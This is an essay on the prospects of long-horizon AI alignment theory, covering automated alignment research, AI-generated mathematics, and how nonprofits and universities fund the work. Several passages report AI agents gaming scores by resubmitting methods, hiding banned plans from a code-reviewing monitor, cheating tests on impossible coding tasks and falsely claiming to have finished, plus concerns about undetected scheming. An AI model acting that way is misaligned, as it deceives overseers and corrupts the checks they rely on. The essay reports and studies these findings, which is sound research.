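Christiano now argues for both theory and a slowdown in AI development. In the November lectures he said that developers on their current path may need to slow down or stop. A slowdown would raise ARC's chance of finishing, and he expects his own research to need one. BetaKit reports that he doubts he will be doing any relevant research in five to ten years unless political decisions slow AI progress.

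## Whether AI systems can speed up alignment theory

If AI systems will soon do mathematics faster than people, a theorist with a ten-year plan might do better to wait for them. Jan Leike of Anthropic and the founders of Resolution both hope for automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work under human direction. Leike would leave the hardest problems to these systems, but Resolution wants people to start on the theory now, because proofs and good definitions would help them tell good AI output from bad.

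### The case for leaving it to machines

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, suggested that people may be unable to find a permanent solution to alignment. He proposed the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts or have access to the open internet. It could work faster than people and try more ideas in parallel. People would then pick out the good ideas, which Leike finds much easier than coming up with them.

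In reply to the objection that people might not recognise the best AI-generated alignment proposal, Leike argues that if they can't evaluate a proposal even with an AI's help, they will have the same trouble with proposals from other people. A theorem from ARC, for example, needs competent readers as much as one from an AI does.

By January 2026 he thought the goal was close. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that researchers have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, but don't have to align superintelligence themselves. If people could have solved the problem, such a model could solve it too. Claude was already writing almost all of his colleagues' research code. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

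Leike calls tasks "fuzzy" when they lack a clear standard of success. He admitted that Anthropic worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. He doesn't think this has to hold up automated research, because researchers can measure progress in several areas of alignment. In other areas, they could let models try many things, keep the most interesting findings and have the models replicate them. In April, after Anthropic's agents had outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, Leike (2026) wrote that most alignment research takes judgement to evaluate. He said the company had chosen the weak supervision problem because progress on it would let agents work on more of that research.

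*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) proposes a similar order of work. AI systems would first do a huge amount of experimental research, and people would use the results to help automate conceptual research safely. Most long-horizon theory would come late, when AI systems could do much of it.

One commenter on Leike's 2022 proposal thought AI systems that automate alignment research were a major reason the commenter's own research might not matter. The commenter still considered human alignment research about as important as preparing to automate it, because the handover to AI could fail in many ways. Doing a lot of alignment research may also be a good way to learn how to automate it.

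### The case for starting with theory

Resolution argues in its launch announcement that theory makes more automation possible. A thousand AI agents can produce more findings than people can follow up, so somebody has to decide which ones are worth pursuing. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, and a computer can check it, whereas an experiment supports a claim about the setting in which someone ran it. Resolution says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds. Nobody has measured these ratios, but the reasoning is sound.

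The founders also want to use both theory and experiments to screen out false progress. Suppose agents propose 1,000 methods, of which 10 work. An experimental test passes all 10 good methods and 5% of the bad ones, leaving about 60 candidates, of which roughly one in six is good. If a theoretical test is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, it cuts the bad candidates from about 50 to two or three, so about four in five of the remaining methods are good. A second experimental test that tends to make the same mistakes as the first would remove far fewer bad methods.

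AI systems can speed up alignment theory only if somebody has a theory to test against. Resolution thinks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models can't match the best human researchers' judgement about what to prove. It plans to bring experts together, let them direct many machine-run projects, and collect data from which models might learn to make such choices. Much of the work will be mundane, such as using one model to check the results of a model from another family.

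The founders aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are honest. Their bet depends on AI systems being good at proofs, and there is now a good deal of evidence that they are.

### What machines have proved

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers, compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

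Unsolved problems are a harder test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 open problems posed or studied by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected because he considered them both difficult and significant. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of \$300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the problem's claim in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

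GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It found a counterexample to one conjecture in 15 hours for \$218 and proved another in 16 hours for \$247. Four other models solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. Most attempts failed, so the five solutions cost over \$220,000 in total, about \$44,000 each.

The Lean requirement makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mostly because the written proof could cite a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

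Progress since then has been quick. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people or machines as of 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

That release, which OpenAI published on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, produced by a model the company had not made public. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

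A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 others. By late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

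Many of these results may hold up, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release had begun a new era for mathematics. But researchers also have to be able to use them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

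Lean can't help with that, nor can it confirm that a formal statement matches the question a mathematician meant to ask. Epoch had Bloom review each statement that an AI system had translated into Lean. The questions in this case already existed, but picking out the significant ones still took Bloom's judgement.

### Alignment tasks with and without a score

The best evidence from alignment itself comes from tasks that a computer can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults in language models, such as deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small models and compared scores on a shared leaderboard. The researchers rejected any method that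 noticeably damaged the model's general abilities, and barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers.

For every fault, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvement didn't generalise when agents worked towards only one benchmark, so the results depended heavily on people having chosen several good ones.

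Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The researchers had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about \$4 an hour, and the researchers were paid \$150.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They could revise a method after seeing its score, but the researchers couldn't. For each fault, the agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with roughly four human ideas. If all the ideas were equally good and scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four about one. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging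 the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to hide a banned plan from the system that reviewed their code. The method reported for each fault was never one of these 39, but the researchers point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

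The important limit for theory is the choice of tasks. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public benchmarks, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. In ARC's vault example of that problem, there are no known correct answers for the cases that matter.

Research without a benchmark has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions, so that the agents couldn't find the answers online. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, which has clear tests of success. But the researchers who had written the original submissions reviewed the agents' papers as a whole and rejected both. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the questions were about machine learning in general.

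### How convincing research could be wrong

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gap could be dangerous even if no AI system sabotages the research. All four authors worked at UK AISI at the time, and two of them, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, later helped found Resolution.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their own successors. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the research will look convincing but contain errors nobody has noticed. They set aside the cases where the agents are already scheming or where researchers know they have not found a solution.

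They begin by arguing that developers can't safely put a very capable AI system in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does. Developers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, then judge how much the results reveal about the real case. People have no reliable way to check that judgement, and experts may share the same mistaken view.

Training on human approval can make an agent's errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's early papers contain 100 errors and reviewers notice 80. Training then teaches the agent to avoid those 80, and its papers look flawless because reviewers miss the 20 that remain. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model being tested can recognize the test. Reviewers who are pressed to get through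 a lot of work will miss more errors. Some correct alignment methods might also depend on arguments that people can't follow.

Models already produce misleading work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch most such cases today, but catching them will be harder when people can't do the task themselves.

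The next problem is how to combine many results. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each provide evidence that halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But they may all rely on the same assumption about how models behave. If there is still a 20% chance that the assumption is false, which would make the papers worthless, the chance of scheming is about 10%, and more papers with the same assumption wouldn't lower it.

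Human researchers share assumptions too, but AI agents may also share weights, training data and a training process. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in their experiment, where 98% of the methods their agents proposed against flattery relied on the same basic technique. In OpenAI's release, one wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake put nobody in danger. In alignment, however, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system, and people might discover the mistake too late to correct it.

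Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. Developers could train agents on related tasks that people can check, then rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people can't check. But that requires knowing how models generalise, which is a main question in alignment research. Developers could also use debate or a similar scheme to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Existing schemes have no good way to combine the easier judgements when their uncertainties are correlated, and people will still need to make some of those judgements. Bowkis and colleagues list learning theory among the ways to make progress, so some theory may have to come before safe automation.

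Pfau made a similar argument in the comments on *Alignment is not solved*. He added that apparently mechanical work involves judgement calls throughout, such as what to plot, so people can't just inspect the few places where judgement matters. Leike agreed that shared errors were a concern. He expects people to keep checking the important results for some time, which would let them notice such errors and instruct the models to avoid them. He also thinks most of the small judgement calls don't matter much.

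That may be enough while people understand the research. But the argument weakens Leike's claim that human and machine proposals face the same difficulty. Reviewers are used to human mistakes, which tend to vary from person to person. A large set of machine proposals could all share one flaw, and training could have removed every sign of it that a reviewer would notice.

### Whether proofs escape the problem

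Bowkis and colleagues themselves use mathematical proof as an example of a task with a clear standard. If a proof has to pass a reliable checker, an agent can't get a false step accepted by making it persuasive. One general theorem might also replace hundreds of experiments, leaving fewer pieces of evidence to combine. To that extent, Resolution is right that theory is safer to automate.

But the checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Suppose an agent is asked to show that a form of debate is safe. It represents two debaters' strategies as numbers $x$ and $y$, where 0 means honesty. One debater tries to minimize $xy$ and the other tries to maximize it. The agent proves that $x=y=0$ is the only pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only their own strategy. The theorem is true, and it seems to show that debate leads to honesty.

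The safety argument also assumes that training ends at that pair. Suppose each debater instead improves its own score in small steps of size $\eta$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,x_t.$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2),$$

so unless the debaters start at exactly 0, every step takes them further from honesty. With $\eta=0.1$, they are about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps. The theorem is still correct, but it describes a situation that this training never reaches.

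An experiment would expose the mistake here, which supports Resolution's plan to test theories in both ways. Someone could also prove a second theorem about the training rule. But other rules reach $x=y=0$ in this game, so a person would still have to decide which rule resembles the training of a real model. There may be no safe experiment to settle that question for a system much more capable than any existing one.

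Agents could also produce many theorems from one bad definition. If a hundred papers define honesty as agreement with what a well-informed viewer would say, their proofs may all be valid, but their results may all fail when the viewer is fooled. This is another case of correlated evidence, because the papers all rely on the same definition.

The long-horizon programmes differ in how much of their work a computer could check.

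| Programme | Task with an automatic check | Judgement left to people |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Find an estimator with a smaller error for the same amount of computation | Whether it is mechanistic in the sense ARC needs |
| Singular learning theory | Prove the value of the learning coefficient for a specified model | Whether results about Bayesian learners apply to ordinary training |
| Debate | Prove that honest debaters win under stated assumptions | Whether training produces debaters that meet the assumptions |
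| Agent foundations | Prove that an agent meets a formal condition for trust | Whether meeting the condition is a good reason to trust it |

ARC's problems look the most suitable for current AI systems, because they include precise conjectures and estimators that a program can score. Resolution points out that ARC's research has produced conjectures in complexity theory, which people or methods from elsewhere in the field might settle. OpenAI's manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in the field, although mathematicians haven't confirmed it. But an agent that only tries to improve an estimator's score might find a cleverer form of sampling rather than a mechanistic method, and ARC would have to recognise this without a formal definition of "mechanistic".

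Agent foundations would benefit least from faster proofs, since its researchers are mainly looking for the right definitions. An AI system could propose many definitions of trust and prove theorems about each, but checking those proofs in Lean wouldn't show which definition developers should use.

People would have to read any alignment theory that AI systems produced, and few could. Arb Research estimated that 1 to 10 people worked on heuristic arguments in 2025. If an AI system produced 700 manuscripts on the subject, ten readers would have 70 each. This shortage of readers is a better reason to do theory now than the hope of finishing it before advanced AI arrives, because people who have spent years on these problems will be better able to notice when a correct proof answers the wrong question.

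## Whether nonprofits and universities can sustain the work

Researchers can spend years on one set of problems only if somebody keeps paying them. Nonprofits and universities have no AI products to release, which may let them wait longer for results than a frontier lab would, and some have. But most of their researchers depend on grants of two or three years, and the leaders of these institutions can lose confidence in a programme long before it is finished.

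### How long the programmes have lasted

| Programme | Time at its host | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations at MIRI | About 11 years (April 2013 to June 2024) | MIRI's leaders stopped expecting results in time |
| Theory at ARC | More than 5 years (since April 2021) | ARC has replaced its main plan more than once |
| Singular learning theory at Timaeus | 2 years and 8 months (October 2023 to June 2026) | Its leaders moved to a larger organisation |
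| Superalignment at OpenAI | 10 months (July 2023 to May 2024) | Its leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it |

Superalignment is the worst case among the labs, so comparing the nonprofits with it makes them look a little better than they should. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has published theorems about agents for years. Still, MIRI kept its team for three and a half years after its larger private project failed, and ARC continued its theory work while Christiano was in government. None of the three nonprofit programmes appears to have stopped because it ran out of money.

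Timaeus was growing when its leaders left. It began with four people and an initial budget of \$145,000, and by early 2025 it had eight people and about \$2.5 million for the year. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi then co-founded Resolution, and other Timaeus researchers joined them. It is unclear from Resolution's launch announcement whether Timaeus will continue as a separate organisation. In July 2026, at least a few weeks after the move, Timaeus was still publishing models under its own name on Hugging Face, including versions of a one-billion-weight Pythia model.

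Timaeus, though a nonprofit, also took on near-term work. In its review of 2024, it said it would work on current safety problems partly to test its methods on real systems and partly to gain the credibility to influence how companies build more advanced ones. It had no release date to meet, but a small organisation has to persuade funders and labs that its theory is worth something, and the easiest way to do that is to show a result on a current model.

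### How one funder judged unfinished theory

The fullest public record of a funder trying to assess long-horizon theory dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI of about \$1.5 million a year for two years. The grant would have paid for four to six more researchers at MIRI, whose budget was then about \$2 million a year. Few people outside MIRI understood its research, so Open Philanthropy set up an unusually thorough review.

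MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five recent results it considered particularly noteworthy. Four concerned uncertainty about mathematics, and one concerned computer systems that reason about computations like their own. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff to see what an additional researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on, since he was one of its four technical advisers. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.

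Two advisers reviewed each of the four written results, and Open Philanthropy commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. No outside academic reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and everyone involved in the decision then met for a day.

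Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on self-reasoning systems, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Together, the results looked like one to three years of work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. The advisers also agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which is the scenario most people in the field are preparing for ten years later.

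Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant but gave MIRI \$500,000, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its verdict because MIRI had worked on these risks for years when hardly anyone else did. It wanted to encourage a variety of approaches and recognise MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem. Part of the money compensated MIRI's staff for the time they spent on the review. Open Philanthropy said it would probably stop renewing its support within two or three years if it saw no stronger case for the research.

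The same review shows that a funder outside the labs can share the labs' scientific outlook. Open Philanthropy guessed that safety research would do best when closely tied to work on the most advanced AI, and it considered it a point in MIRI's favour that supporting MIRI would rarely draw researchers away from the top labs.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed, whether or not the work was good, unless they had much more time to discuss it. If that is right, a negative review is weak evidence against the work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a research programme is valuable, and that a reviewer will be unimpressed 70% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it isn't. An unimpressed reviewer lowers the chance only to 16%, but an enthusiastic one raises it to 43%.

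In 2017 a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy's advisers rated highly wrote a very positive review of logical induction. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), this was the main reason for a new grant to MIRI of \$3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of its budget. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance but saw a more robust case than before that the work might prove extremely valuable.

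MIRI's support rose from \$500,000 for one year to \$1.25 million a year largely because one more reviewer had read a result that the academics hadn't seen. A funder who keeps asking reviewers is likely to find an enthusiast eventually, even if the work has no value. In the example above, ten independent reviews of a worthless programme have a 65% chance of producing at least one impressed reviewer. Open Philanthropy had better grounds than that, since it had looked for a reviewer with this person's standing and interest in safety and found nobody comparably excited before. But when a theory has no practical results to examine, its funding depends heavily on whom the funder asks.

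### Short grants from the same source

Later grants did not cover longer periods. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists another MIRI grant of \$2,652,500 over two years. ARC received \$265,000 in March 2022, according to the funder's text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support*, and \$1.25 million over two years that November, according to the wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. Both entries describe ARC as working on techniques that could be used in existing machine learning systems and still work in more advanced ones. That sounds much closer to practice than ARC's present work on random networks.

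For Timaeus, Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants totalling \$1,557,000, awarded in January 2025.

A ten-year programme funded by three-year grants needs three renewals. If each has an 80% chance of approval, the programme has about a 51% chance of lasting ten years. With two-year grants it needs four renewals, and the chance falls to 41%. Reserves help, and MIRI's reserves at the end of 2024 would have covered about two years of spending. Even so, a theorist whose work will take ten years to produce results has to persuade a funder several times before having any to show.

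All these grants came from the same funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In July 2026, about a month after Resolution's launch, Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) reported the funder's \$160 million grant to the new organisation, about 43 times MIRI's three-year grant of 2017. The base is \$108 million, and the other \$52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Resolution says the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and that Coefficient Giving will be its only funder to start with.

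Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this its largest AI safety grant. Coefficient Giving had committed \$168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and \$351 million in 2025, and expected to pass \$1 billion in 2026. It has simplified its approvals, so a typical grant needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved \$10 million to help Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

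In 2016 the same funder held a day-long meeting, consulted twelve reviewers and had Dewey spend 100 hours on the decision before awarding \$500,000. Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for moving faster: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use money well. Irving and Murfet also had long research records that a funder could judge quickly. But Resolution's case depends on incomplete results from several fields working together, and that claim would be hard to examine closely in six weeks.

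The conditions on the \$52 million concern growth and set no deadline for proving a theorem, so researchers needn't produce a quick result to release the money. The funding is patient in that respect, but the conditions are less helpful as a test of the research, because an organisation can hire well and use a lot of computing power while making little progress on its main problem.

Relying on one funder also means that several programmes could lose support at once. If Coefficient Giving decided, as MIRI's leaders did, that theory could no longer help in time, Resolution might lose its funding at the same moment as other groups that might have taken in its researchers. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once it has shown some success with partly automated research. It mentions the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's expected IPO as possible new sources of philanthropic money.

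That money would bring a conflict of interest. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder himself, welcomed Resolution partly because its independence lets it raise the alarm about the labs. Donors whose wealth is in a lab's shares might want such a warning but still lose money when it becomes public. Resolution would be safer with several large funders whose fortunes don't depend on the same few companies.

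### What universities offer

Singular learning theory exists because a university gave Watanabe time to develop it. He published central results around 2000 and a book in 2009, and Timaeus began applying the theory to alignment in 2023. An AI safety funder in 2000 could hardly have known to support this research. The gap was even longer for Löb's theorem, which was 58 years old when MIRI's researchers used it to describe an obstacle to trust between machines.

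A tenured professor can work on one question for decades without asking anyone to renew the project, but most people in universities can't. A doctoral student typically has three to six years, a postdoctoral contract often lasts two or three, and assistant professors in the United States usually face a tenure decision after about six. At the end of each period, a committee wants to see papers that specialists in an established field respect.

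These incentives favor some kinds of alignment theory over others. A theorem about debate can be published as complexity theory, and a result on learning coefficients as statistics. But a new definition of trust between a machine and its successor has no obvious journal and few qualified referees. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding reviewers for MIRI's work because it didn't always fit an academic subfield, and a tenure committee would have the same difficulty. A young researcher who wants an academic career therefore has good reason to avoid agent foundations, even if she thinks it is very important.

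Outside grants can make such work easier to justify, at least for a while. The UK's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. With £27 million available, the average would be about £450,000 per project. Resolution, whose founders include members of the team that ran the scheme, gives the scheme's size as £30 million. The money came from governments, charities and companies. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside frontier labs.

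One university project bears on a weakness in singular learning theory, whose theorems describe Bayesian learners and not the usual training methods. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method called Energy Conserving Descent. Its designers intend its solutions to follow a known probability distribution, so that researchers can predict where training is likely to end up. Silverstein and Ganguli also want to see whether they can steer training towards a complex, aligned solution when a preference for simplicity would favour a simpler, misaligned one.

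Another project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, applies the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. For example, they study the effects of designing a system to forget certain things on purpose, which people can't do. The scheme also funded LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

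UK AISI's Alignment Project was less suited to a programme that needs ten years. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, a document for applicants, addresses whether the "four-to-six-month project duration" is a strict limit. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so some projects may well run longer. But a project lasting months suits a defined piece of research much better than a search for the right definition.

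The grantees also could not count on a second round. UK AISI had said applications would open in the summer, but by August 2026 its *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely that year, though UK AISI expected to run other academic grants. Professors can get through a gap like this because the university pays their salaries, but a postdoctoral researcher on the same project may have to leave the field.

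Job security isn't enough to keep every researcher at a university. Murfet gave up tenure in pure mathematics at the University of Melbourne to direct research at Timaeus. Whatever his personal reasons, he could have kept studying singular learning theory in Melbourne for as long as he liked. But it is harder for a professor to assemble a full-time team with engineers who can apply the theory to models with billions of weights. Resolution makes a similar comparison, saying that a lot of relevant theory is happening "at academic speed", which it considers too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away.

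Universities also train the people whom nonprofits later hire. Resolution expects to recruit experienced researchers and doesn't currently plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that this could reduce opportunities for those people and has asked for ideas, such as postdoc-like positions. Gillen says the agent foundations team plans to hire interns and junior researchers later. But if senior academics leave for nonprofits faster than universities replace them, the field will get more research done now but have fewer experienced researchers in ten years.

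### Models, computing power and people

Outsiders also work without the labs' best models, which matters more for some programmes than others. ARC is still trying to explain networks with 432 weights, which anyone can run, and agent foundations research needs no model. Timaeus's methods are harder to judge without a frontier model to measure, and researchers will eventually have to test a theory of debate on the systems that would do the debating.

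Nonprofits and universities are at a disadvantage if they want AI systems to speed up the mathematics. OpenAI produced its 722 mathematical manuscripts with a model it hadn't released. If labs keep their best provers to themselves for months at a time, outside theorists will have weaker tools than the companies, even though theory is the outsiders' speciality.

Strong security would make labs more willing to share such models, though Resolution notes that a lab may not be free to decide alone. Good security is expensive, so larger organizations can more easily afford it. A hypothetical cost of \$3 million a year would have exceeded Timaeus's entire funding for 2025 but would be a modest part of Resolution's budget. Even with good security in place, a lab could still refuse access.

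The grant will also pay for AI systems to help with reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments, but Resolution doesn't plan any large training runs. It could develop a change to training and test it on modest models, but it would need a lab to test whether the change works on the largest ones. Smaller groups have even fewer resources, although the Alignment Project offered its grantees cloud computing and credits for using commercial models.

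Resolution offers pay well above the norm at universities and nonprofits but won't match the shares that labs give their staff. This may be enough for people who already prefer independence, but it will appeal less to an engineer who could do interesting safety research at a lab and become rich.

The shortage of experienced people may be harder to fix than the shortage of money. Resolution's target of 40 to 80 full-time staff is comparable to the total that Arb Research estimated for eight theoretical agendas. Not all of Resolution's staff will be theorists, but it couldn't reach that size by recruiting only existing alignment theorists without hiring away most of those at other groups. Resolution itself says that a lack of experienced researchers to found new organisations is limiting how much funding can be used, and that its own recruiting may worsen the shortage.

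Mathematicians and physicists from outside alignment are the obvious alternative, and Tsimerman's institute may bring some in. They would need time to learn which problems matter, which is easier to arrange when a field has many small groups with a few senior people in each than when most senior people have moved to the same employer.

### One organisation with several directors

Resolution's founders worry about this concentration and have planned a federated structure. A handful of research directors will report to Irving, each with substantial freedom to decide what their group studies, how it works and whom it hires. The research areas aren't fixed and will depend partly on which directors join. The founders hope each group will keep the focus and distinct culture of a small team while sharing security, engineers and computing power.

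The agent foundations team's announcement that it was joining is an early sign that the structure allows disagreement. In it, Gillen wrote that joining did not mean endorsing everything else at Resolution. He had worried that Resolution's work on automation might also make AI systems more capable in general, though his best guess was that it would avoid such research. He said the team expected to disagree at times with other groups' priorities, and that Resolution planned to publish some of these discussions.

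Several things still push the groups towards the same kind of work. They share a chief and a funder, and many of their staff share an office in Berkeley. Resolution thinks most of its impact will come if automation succeeds, which favours problems that AI systems can make progress on. The conditional part of the grant also gives it a reason to expand work that needs more computing power. Under these conditions, an unusual idea can lose out without anyone forbidding it, because other groups may make a better case for the next few posts.

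Separate organisations protect unusual ideas better in one respect, because a researcher who loses an argument at one can move to another. When MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, some of the researchers eventually joined Resolution. If Resolution employs most alignment theorists and makes the same decision, they will have fewer places to go. ARC remains independent and is growing. Simplex is also independent, and Resolution names it as another theory organisation that is expanding. It studies neural networks using computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction from physics.

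Resolution also has a small budget for funding outside research and has promised to recommend smaller organisations to funders. Both should help, but they give Resolution influence over groups that compete with it for staff. Direct grants from Coefficient Giving or another funder would better protect those groups' independence.

The agent foundations team, which has set no deadline, will be the hardest test of the federation. If the team still exists after Resolution's horizon of two or three years, and has money to hire its junior researchers despite having no practical result, Resolution will have been more patient with long-horizon theory than MIRI's leaders could be in the end.
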